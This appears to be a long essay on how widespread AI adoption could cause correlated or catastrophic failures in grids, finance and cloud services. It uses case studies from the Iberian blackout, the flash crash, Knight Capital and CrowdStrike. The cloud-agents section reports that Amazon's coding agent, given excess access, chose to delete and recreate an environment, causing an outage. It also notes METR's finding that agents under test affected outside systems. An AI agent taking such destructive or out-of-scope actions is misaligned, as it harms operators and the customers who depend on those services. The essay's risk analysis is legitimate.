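ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, told the press that the blackout in Spain and Portugal was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage. Its 49-member expert panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected or rapidly cut their output.

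In the half hour before the collapse, power twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped these oscillations, but some of their measures also tended to raise the voltage. Many renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed, so they did little to bring it down.

Generators on the Iberian Peninsula began to disconnect at 12:32 p.m. Some had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down, so it rose further when they disconnected, and automatic protection then disconnected more plants. The peninsula's grid lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and relays opened the lines to France. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

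Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy (PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*). Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied wrongdoing.

AI did not cause this blackout either, but it could help prevent a similar one. ERCOT lists tracing the source of oscillations as a potential use of machine learning, and IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes early detection of voltage instability as an emerging one. A warning during the half hour of oscillations would have given operators time to act. Once the generators began to disconnect, nobody could have read, checked and carried out a recommendation in time. Only automatic control could have responded, and the evidence about AI is weakest there. The whole collapse took less time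 than a single step in the French competitions.

A trained controller could also have made things worse. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so no model could have learned from an earlier one. Cutting off customers, the usual remedy for a power shortage, tends to raise the voltage. A model that had learned this remedy from ordinary emergencies might have applied it when the voltage was already too high.

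This case fits the argument about a few critical positions less well than the Ohio case does. Better voltage control at a few large plants might have stopped the collapse, but widespread small devices contributed to it. Rooftop solar units disconnected along with large plants. No single rooftop unit was critical, but many of them reacted to the same voltage in the same way.

### How large blackouts get

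Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, like losses from nuclear accidents. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues found this pattern in 15 years of North American records. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) compared these results with data from countries including Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In most of these records, blackouts at least ten times as large are only about two to ten times rarer. If sizes followed a thin-tailed exponential distribution instead, blackouts at least ten times the average size would be about 8,000 times rarer than those of at least average size.

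The estimates are rough because few very large blackouts have occurred. The pattern must also stop holding above some size, since a grid cannot lose more power than it carries.

Dobson and colleagues suggest that grids drift back towards their limits. Engineers strengthen them after a blackout, but then demand grows and operators use up the new margin. In some of their simulations, measures that prevented small blackouts eventually made large ones more likely. AI could have the same effect if it helped operators push more power through existing lines and they came to depend on the extra capacity. Nobody has yet shown this on a real grid. Researchers could test it by comparing how close grids run to their limits before and after operators adopt such tools.

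### How far relays and reserves limit a software error

Grid engineers can reasonably argue that their safeguards limit the damage from any software error. A relay works from its own measurements, so a bad forecast cannot stop it from isolating a short circuit. Reserves cover a shortage whatever its cause. In 2025 the separation from France helped keep the collapse from spreading, and the rest of Europe had no disturbance apart from a brief loss of power in a small area near the Spanish border. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for North America's grid, reported that the grid also performed reliably in 2025 but warned that the margin for error was shrinking (American Public Power Association (2026)).

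But a relay's main purpose is to protect equipment, which it can do even while the grid around it collapses. In both blackouts, relays spread the failure by disconnecting one component after another. They eventually contained it, but in 2025 only after two whole countries had lost power.

The N-1 rule has a similar gap, because it protects against the loss of only one component, and only if operators know about the loss and have time to adjust. An error that hides a failed line, as in Ohio, leaves the grid unprotected against the next failure without operators knowing. A controller that wrongly switched ten lines at once would immediately exceed what the rule covers.

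Blackouts can do enormous harm even when safeguards keep the grid from collapsing. In February 2021, cold weather shut down many power plants in Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off millions of customers to prevent a total collapse. More than 200 people died in the storm and the outages, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. That range includes the $100 billion threshold that some researchers use to define a catastrophe. An AI error alone would be unlikely to shut down so many plants for days, but it could worsen an existing shortage.

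The engineers' defence is therefore convincing for most forecast errors, which develop slowly and are usually visible to operators. It is much weaker for errors that hide the state of the grid or change many devices at once. Most current uses of machine learning belong to the safer group, but alarm assistants move towards the riskier one.

Grid operators could test whether their crews would notice a failed AI alarm assistant before relying on them to do so. California's grid operator, CAISO, has a training simulator with 18 operator consoles. Trainers there could replay the afternoon of the 2003 blackout with an assistant that has silently lost its data, and time how long crews take to notice. During the actual blackout, FirstEnergy's operators took nearly an hour and a half to realize that their alarm system had failed.

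## Finance, shared software and failures that strike many users at once

Ordinary AI deployments could fail together, as rooftop solar units did in the Iberian blackout. Widespread adoption could then cause a catastrophe even if no single deployment was critical.

In a common-cause failure, many deployments fail at once because they share a model, a supplier, data or an update. Unlike a cascading failure, it doesn't spread from one part to the next. For example, a bad update might crash every computer in an office at once.

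Engineers worry about common causes of failure because they can disable a system and its backup together. If a server and its spare are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each server's downtime comes from a fault in software they share, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. A second spare with the same software would hardly help.

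The same effect changes the earlier example, in which a million office deployments failed independently and cost about $100 million a year, at $10,000 per failure. Suppose instead that the deployments fail only when they all receive the same faulty update, which happens once in 100 years on average. The exposure formula still gives $100 million a year, but the deployments now lose $10 billion all at once.

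| Office deployments | How they fail | Pattern of losses | Chance of a $100 billion event in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | Independently | About $100 million every year | Practically zero |
| 1 million | All together | $10 billion once in 100 years | Zero |
| 10 million | Independently | About $1 billion every year | Practically zero |
| 10 million | All together | $100 billion once in 100 years | 1 in 100 |

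In the last row, the office software has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 billion loss, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the grid deployment in the earlier example. Widespread use can therefore change the chance of a catastrophe if the users share something that can fail.

The cost per failure might not stay at $10,000. A firm whose software fails can normally hire a repair company or send customers to a competitor, but not if those firms are down too. But a fault that hits everyone is easy to notice, and the supplier might reverse it within an hour.

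Finance is a good test of this argument because thousands of firms react to the same prices within seconds, and regulators can reconstruct what happened from trading records.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices fell 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated together. Their summary, edited in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes two crises in quick succession.

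The first was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled traders, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning.

1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
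2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. From 2:41 p.m. they sold most of what they had accumulated, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.
3. These firms then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

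The fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute was 900. If volume tripled because traders were reselling the same contracts to one another, the target rose to 2,700, even if nobody new wanted to buy. The program finished selling in 20 minutes. The fund had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

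The second crisis hit individual shares. The sudden fall triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, and a significant number then withdrew from the market. With few genuine offers left, some orders matched placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 for long. The first crisis therefore resembles what Perrow called a system accident, in which small problems interact in a way nobody expected. The second was closer to a common-cause failure, because one fall in prices set off safeguards at many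 firms at once. Each firm had good reason to pause, but the market needed some of them to keep buying.

A list of critical positions would have included the E-mini market, but probably not the mutual fund's selling program whose effects spread through it. Similarly, a fault in the water-purifying equipment at Three Mile Island spread through the reactor's cooling. But the second crisis also required many firms to have similar safeguards, so the crash is evidence that both critical deployments and widespread adoption matter.

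### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who missed one of the firm's eight order-routing servers when installing new code.

The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it also moved the counter that told the function when an order was complete, without testing the function again. When 212 customer orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, it kept sending trades to the market, 4 million in all.

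Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then had the same old function as the eighth, so the attempted repair turned a fault on one server into a common-cause failure of all eight.

Knight could have found its problem by itself; the SEC wrote that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. The mutual fund could have chosen a program with a price limit, but it could not have tested by itself how everyone else's programs would respond. Testing each firm's software separately therefore protects well against a failure like Knight's but poorly against one caused by different firms' programs interacting.

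Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 shares by more than 10%, but the wider market kept working and Knight bore most of the cost. In the flash crash, by contrast, firms with no connection to the mutual fund stopped trading, and small investors' automatic sell orders went through at absurd prices.

### Circuit breakers

After the flash crash, regulators extended the use of circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far. They introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share that moved 10% in five minutes. The crash had not triggered the existing circuit breakers for the whole market. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* lists today's market-wide thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, the last of which closes the market for the day. During the 2010 crash, the market fell to roughly 9% below the previous day's close, which would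 now halt trading.

A halt gives people time to check their data and return with new orders, but circuit breakers leave several gaps:

- They respond to prices, so they cannot catch a faulty payment system or a lending model that approves bad loans for months.
- They don't cover much of the trading in bonds and currencies, which takes place outside exchanges.
- They can encourage people to sell before a halt. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had closed the market early on two days.
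- They cannot keep a market open. In November 2025 a cooling fault at a data centre halted CME's futures trading for hours, as investingLive's *Ongoing issues have halted trade at the CME for an extended time* (2025) reported at the time.

A trading pause also works only if some traders return with a different view. In 2010, buyers returned after a five-second pause. If most traders relied on AI models that made the same error, they could spend a ten-minute halt confirming the wrong conclusion and then keep selling.

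### How AI could synchronise markets

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make financial crises much faster. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to keep lending or withdraw its money before others do. The last to withdraw loses most, so an AI system that predicts its competitors well will withdraw as soon as it predicts that they will. In ordinary times the same skill could calm markets, because AI systems would quickly correct small pricing errors.

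The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models and data could take increasingly similar positions and then act alike under stress. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models this for AI wealth advisers that share market data and risk models and are built on a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular uses). If a fall in prices makes many of the advisers recommend selling, their clients' orders push prices down further, and the lower prices feed into the next risk check.

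Fast price moves can also strain clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and hold collateral in case one of them cannot pay. When prices swing, a clearing house demands more collateral, often on the same day. Firms that need cash then sell assets, which can move prices again. Payment systems could stall if every bank's software delayed outgoing payments as a precaution, because each bank would be waiting for money that the others were holding back.

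Most of this remains a projection. There seems to be no well-documented case so far of a modern AI model causing a market-wide crash or a payment failure on a national scale. However, close relatives of each mechanism have appeared without one:

| Mechanism | Observed without modern AI | Projected with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar trading | Fixed-rule programs deepened the 2010 flash crash | AI advisers tell many clients to sell the same assets |
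| Bank runs | Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in 2023 | AI agents move deposits within minutes |
| Demands for collateral | British pension funds sold government bonds together in 2022 | AI trading moves prices so fast that many firms need cash at once |
| Shared suppliers | A cooling fault halted CME's futures trading in 2025 | One AI provider's failure stops fraud checks at many banks |

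Regulators have paid particular attention to shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, identified dependence on outside providers and concentration among them as key vulnerabilities in 2024 and returned to the subject a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). The European Central Bank also warned about heavy reliance on a few providers in its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026).

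In August 2026 the chair of the Financial Stability Board, Andrew Bailey, urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Bailey was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, which are not accidents, but a botched update to the same shared technology could disrupt the same firms.

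The FSB has also drawn up 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. The June 2026 draft included board oversight, model selection and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). These practices could prevent another failure like Knight Capital's, but they seem less suited to preventing another flash crash, because a bank that examines its own model thoroughly still won't know how closely that model resembles its competitors' models.

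### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Firms could try to avoid failing together by buying AI from different companies. This helps less if the companies' models make the same mistakes, and there is good evidence that they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

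Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they had different developers and designs. A bank that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain less diversity than it expects.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong, and how often both fail matters just as much for a common-cause failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions.

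A majority vote of all 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%, because the models with the right answer were often outvoted. If the 15 models had made independent errors and each had been right only 75% of the time, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions about real events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. But the measure can exaggerate how alike the models' reasoning is, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a bias.

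Correlation limits how much safety comes from using more models. If N models each have errors with variance v, and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of their average error is:

variance = (1 − r) × v ÷ N + r × v

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models have about half the variance of one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same idea to the capital a firm would need to cover its AI agents' losses. In the paper's model, a firm needs $2,245 for one agent, but only $153 per agent for 256 independent agents. If the agents share a base model, the firm needs about five times as much as it would for independent ones.

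Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what correlated models could do to a market. They first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that was not explained by the gap between price and true value. More capable models were more alike in this part of their trading. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found.

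Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market in which language models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the models' share of trading grew. The researchers also gave every model the same commentary, which claimed that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high. When models with this commentary did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

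The experiment is useful evidence that similar models can steady or destabilise a market, depending on whether their shared information is right, but it says little about how often they would destabilise one. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether the models followed instructions. The market also had only one asset and no professional human traders who might have profited by betting against the models.

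Shared models also have an advantage, because a supplier can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas separate models would each need their own repair. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) warns against condemning shared models through a quick analogy with farmers who plant a single crop, though the paper is about fairness in decisions such as hiring and lending, not about crashes.

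Using several AI suppliers probably protects firms better against outages than against model errors. Suppliers' data centres seldom fail at the same time unless they depend on the same cloud service, but models trained on much the same data may misinterpret the same news.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update made CrowdStrike's software try to read memory it should not have read, and because the software ran in the innermost layer of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

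Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Even so, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. That is 54 times the lowest published threshold for a national-level event, $100 million, and about a twentieth of the $100 billion that some researchers treat as catastrophic. A faulty update to a shared AI model could spread in the same way, although AI did not cause this outage.

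The outage did so much harm because many airlines, hospitals and banks had given the same software deep access to their machines. Crashing 8.5 million home computers would have been far less harmful, and if the update had crashed the computers of only one hospital, ambulances could have taken patients to another. The figure of 1% doesn't reflect this, because it gives equal weight to a teenager's laptop and an airline's check-in desk.

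A defender of the depth argument could reasonably count CrowdStrike's update system as a critical position, but it was critical only because so many organisations had bought the software. Each new customer added to the harm that one bad update could do. For shared suppliers, then, widespread adoption creates critical positions, which weakens the premise that critical positions do not track general adoption.

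The reply could also become circular if analysts called a supplier critical only after it failed. Regulators can avoid this by naming critical suppliers in advance, as European financial regulators began to do in November 2025. Such a list needs regular revision, because a supplier can become critical without changing its product.

Suppliers can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first updated 1% of the affected machines and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But staged releases catch only faults that appear quickly. Knight's defective code sat on its servers for seven years before a reused setting switched it on. A shared AI model could likewise pass every stage of a release and fail only under new market conditions, after every customer had it.

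## How AI reaches critical infrastructure without a decision to deploy it there

CrowdStrike's customers chose to install its software, but AI can also affect a critical system without the operator having approved its use there. For example, a water company that bans AI from its control room may own a pump controller whose supplier adds a trained model in a later update.

If such routes are common, they further weaken the premise that AI use in critical positions does not rise with general adoption, because ordinary products would bring AI into those positions as more people used it.

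### AI features in products that operators already own

Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the US cyber agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC, and partners issued in December 2025, warns that some of these devices now come with AI built in, and that this AI may need an internet connection to work. The agencies' examples include models that predict changes in a grid's frequency, and local controllers that use small trained models to balance loads or keep a process in a safe state.

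A buyer who approves a controller that contains an AI model may consider only the controller's price and valves. If the model misclassifies a normal rise in pressure as a fault, it could shut down a working pump, and the operator's engineers might not know the model is there when they look for the cause.

AI was already reaching critical infrastructure this way before chatbots. In a 2024 workshop report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that infrastructure companies had relied for years on commercial security software that uses AI to detect malicious activity. One participant called responsibility for AI risk a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to one another, which suggests that in some companies nobody checks what the products contain.

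There is good evidence that vendors bring AI into critical systems. But it comes from guidance and workshops, not accident investigations, so it shows little about how often the AI features fail or how much harm they do.

### AI-written code and hurried repairs

A programmer who uses AI to write control software can introduce an error into a plant that runs no AI. Engineers can test the finished code like any other, but testing takes time. After a run of outages in November 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that engineers write code much faster with AI and that overloaded reviewers may miss mistakes.

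That month Microsoft's email service failed, a network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, and a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI did not cause the outages. Microsoft said neither AI nor agents caused its outage, and the Federal Aviation Administration blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures and had nothing to do with AI-written code. The cluster may not have been unusual. The tracking service Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in one week, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages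 over 30 days, compared with a typical five.

AI may also have contributed to the outages by finding security flaws so quickly that companies rushed to repair them. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, notes that AI models found thousands of flaws within a few months, and that staff with less time to prepare a repair are more likely to make a mistake. In November the US National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified messages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly after repairs to PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that AI had helped find the flaws in PHP.

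If Clayton was right, AI helped take down a classified network without malfunctioning, and this holds whether or not the NSA had adopted any AI itself. But the evidence for his account is mainly one official's remarks in a television interview, and the NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Slower repairs would not necessarily have been safer, because they would have left the network open to attack for longer.

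### Chatbots that staff use without permission

In an August 2026 survey of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that staff use without approval or documentation. They mention troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents as possible uses.

Suppose a technician asks a public chatbot how to clear an error on a protective relay. The chatbot gives a setting for an older model of the relay, and the technician enters it. The company's records show an authorised employee making an ordinary change, so an investigator could easily attribute any resulting failure to human error alone.

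In a similar case, Amazon said in March 2026 that one of several recent outages at its online shop involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed its own systems for letting one mistake have such a broad effect, and said that none of the outages involved AI-written code. However, according to news reports summarised by Fortune (2026), internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting that discussed them. They may have done so to correct an error or to avoid embarrassment.

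The Amazon incident shows how AI advice can reach a live system through someone authorized to change it, though Amazon did not say that the engineer lacked permission to use the tool, and a shop is not a critical system. The incident doesn't show how often this happens in control rooms, where staff have good reason to hide unapproved use. Anonymous surveys of operators would probably give better figures than company records.

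### Office systems that operations depend on

A failure in a company's office computers can stop the infrastructure it runs. The best-known example, the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of May 2021, followed a deliberate attack and did not involve AI. Criminals locked the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. Within about an hour of finding the demand, staff shut down the whole pipeline, which supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that they did so to keep the attackers' software out of the pipeline's control systems. The company began restarting the pipeline five days later, after many petrol stations had run dry.

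An AI agent could cause a similar stoppage by accident. If it corrupted a fuel company's orders, the pumps would still work, but nobody would know whose fuel was in which tank. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that companies typically use language models in their business networks, not in the systems that control equipment, so those networks are a likely place for such a mistake.

The Colonial case is strong evidence that operations can depend on office computers, but weaker evidence of what an AI error would do. Colonial's staff stopped the pipeline because malicious software might spread. A billing mistake by an AI would give them less reason to stop, and they might be able to keep pumping and correct the invoices later.

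### AI agents inside cloud services

Hospitals, banks and utilities rent computing from cloud companies, which may use AI agents to maintain their own services. These customers may therefore depend on AI agents even if they have not approved any themselves.

The most discussed case is a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* gives both the newspaper's account and Amazon's. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another outage small but "entirely foreseeable".

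Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same problem could have occurred with any tool. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the outage. It also called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

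The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Someone gave the agent too much access, and the agent apparently used it to delete something. Amazon's explanation establishes who was responsible, but an engineer with the same access might well have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

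This is fairly good evidence that agents can interrupt cloud services, but almost no evidence that they have yet endangered a critical one. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Agents also pose a risk to organizations other than the companies that deploy them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had affected outside systems.

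### Data centres that disconnect together

AI also affects the grid simply by using electricity. Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries and generators when the voltage dips. If many of them switch at once, the grid suddenly has too much power, and its frequency and voltage rise.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how a faulty component on a power line led to the loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand on 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres had controls that counted the dips and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. The grid's protection and the data centres' controls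 had both worked as intended, but nobody had planned for how they would interact.

A larger event followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026. After a line failed, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own generators. This raised the voltage, so more data centres disconnected, and the total reached about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of PJM's demand at the time. PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes, inside the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow.

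PJM said in August that the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts. In November, PJM (2026) asked the federal energy regulator to approve new rules and wrote that such events "posed serious threats" to reliability and safety. Both statements can be true, because the operators coped this time but the losses are growing. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of these large computing loads and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. If the same share of the larger total disconnected, the grid would lose about 15,000 MW within moments. This projection is crude because new data centres may be spread more widely and the proposed rules would require them to stay connected through routine disturbances.

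POWER Magazine reports that developers copied designs from site to site, so their data centres respond to a dip in the same way, which is part of the danger. The rooftop solar units in the Iberian blackout had a similar weakness.

This is the best-documented indirect route, but the one in which AI matters least. No model made a mistake, and the controls followed fixed rules. Data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and NERC (2026) found that cryptocurrency mines disconnect in much the same way. A list of AI accidents could reasonably leave these events out, but they are relevant to widespread adoption because every additional user of AI adds a little to the demand that can disappear all at once.

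### Listing what depends on AI

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and of anything that relies on them. They also recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, report signs that the AI may give bad advice, and let operators switch those features off. A large utility could insist on such terms, but a small water company may have to accept whatever its supplier offers.

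An inventory works better for some routes than for others:

| Route | What an operator could record | What the record might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor features | Which devices contain a model, and where it runs | A feature that arrives in an update |
| AI-written code | Which suppliers use AI to write software | Code that suppliers obtained from others |
| Unapproved chatbots | Visits to chatbot websites from company computers | Questions typed into a personal phone |
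| Office systems | Which operations need which office systems | Dependencies that appear only in an outage |
| Cloud agents | Which cloud services operations use | What the provider lets its agents change |
| Data centres | The size and protection settings of each site | How many sites will react to the same disturbance |

Thapa and colleagues say that tools for listing AI dependencies are immature and that operators often can't inspect the models vendors control. They add that even a complete inventory would not prove that a system behaves safely. But an operator with one would know what to switch off when a supplier announced a fault.

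Switching AI off helps only if something else can do its job. The agencies recommend setting limits beyond which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and training staff to check AI output with other instruments or their own senses. An operator could test these fallbacks by disabling every known AI feature for a few hours on a quiet day, with engineers standing by, and adding anything that stopped unexpectedly to the inventory.

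### Whether ordinary safeguards stop most errors

Infrastructure engineers protect against indirect routes by isolating control systems from office networks, testing changes before installing them, and keeping ways to run equipment by hand. An AI error would have to get past all of these safeguards to do physical harm. The agencies also recommend sending data out of control networks without giving AI systems standing access to those networks, so that a malfunctioning office agent could read a pump's temperature but not change its speed.

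These safeguards seem to prevent physical damage better than they prevent interruptions. Colonial's staff kept control of the pipeline, but the fuel still stopped flowing. The company ran one section by hand for a limited time, which helped but couldn't replace the whole system. Testing also misses some bugs. One of the two behind Microsoft's November outage had gone undetected for three months, according to Deutscher.

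Safeguards that work at most sites may still be inadequate if the other sites fail together. Suppose a faulty AI feature reaches 1,000 electrical substations. Isolation makes it harmless at 800, and testing catches it at 150 of the remaining 200. The safeguards protect 95% of the substations, but the other 50 could still fail at the same moment, far more than the N-1 rule covers. But if the engineers who caught the fault warned the supplier in time, the supplier could withdraw the feature everywhere.

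There is little direct evidence about how far such failures would spread. Thapa and colleagues retained 226 sources, of which only 23 dealt with AI failures spreading between systems, and they call the evidence sparse.

Widespread AI adoption exposes critical infrastructure through indirect routes, though the link is stronger for some routes than for others. People usually have some time to notice errors that pass through a chatbot or an office system, and most of these errors will probably result in outages lasting hours or days. Vendor features and data centres are more worrying, because many sites can react in the same way within seconds, before anyone could take manual control.

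## Whether high-consequence sectors adopt AI later or sooner than others

AI can reach a critical system through a vendor's update or a shared supplier, but a hospital, airline or army usually still has to choose to integrate it deeply. The longer these organisations wait, the more regulators can learn from small failures elsewhere.

### The case for a long lag

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow adoption of AI will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on a list of about 50 machine learning applications that predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will be mistreated. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression with a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and none of the applications used transformers,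 the design behind today's language models.

They attribute much of this lag to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will face. Their main example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a prescription is a very good predictor in old records. But a warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when those antibiotics haven't been prescribed yet.

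Regulation also slows adoption, as with the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices in the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor think that reckless companies also do worse in the market. Of the four developers of self-driving cars they compare, Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. These outcomes are consistent with their view, but four companies are too few to show that caution caused success.

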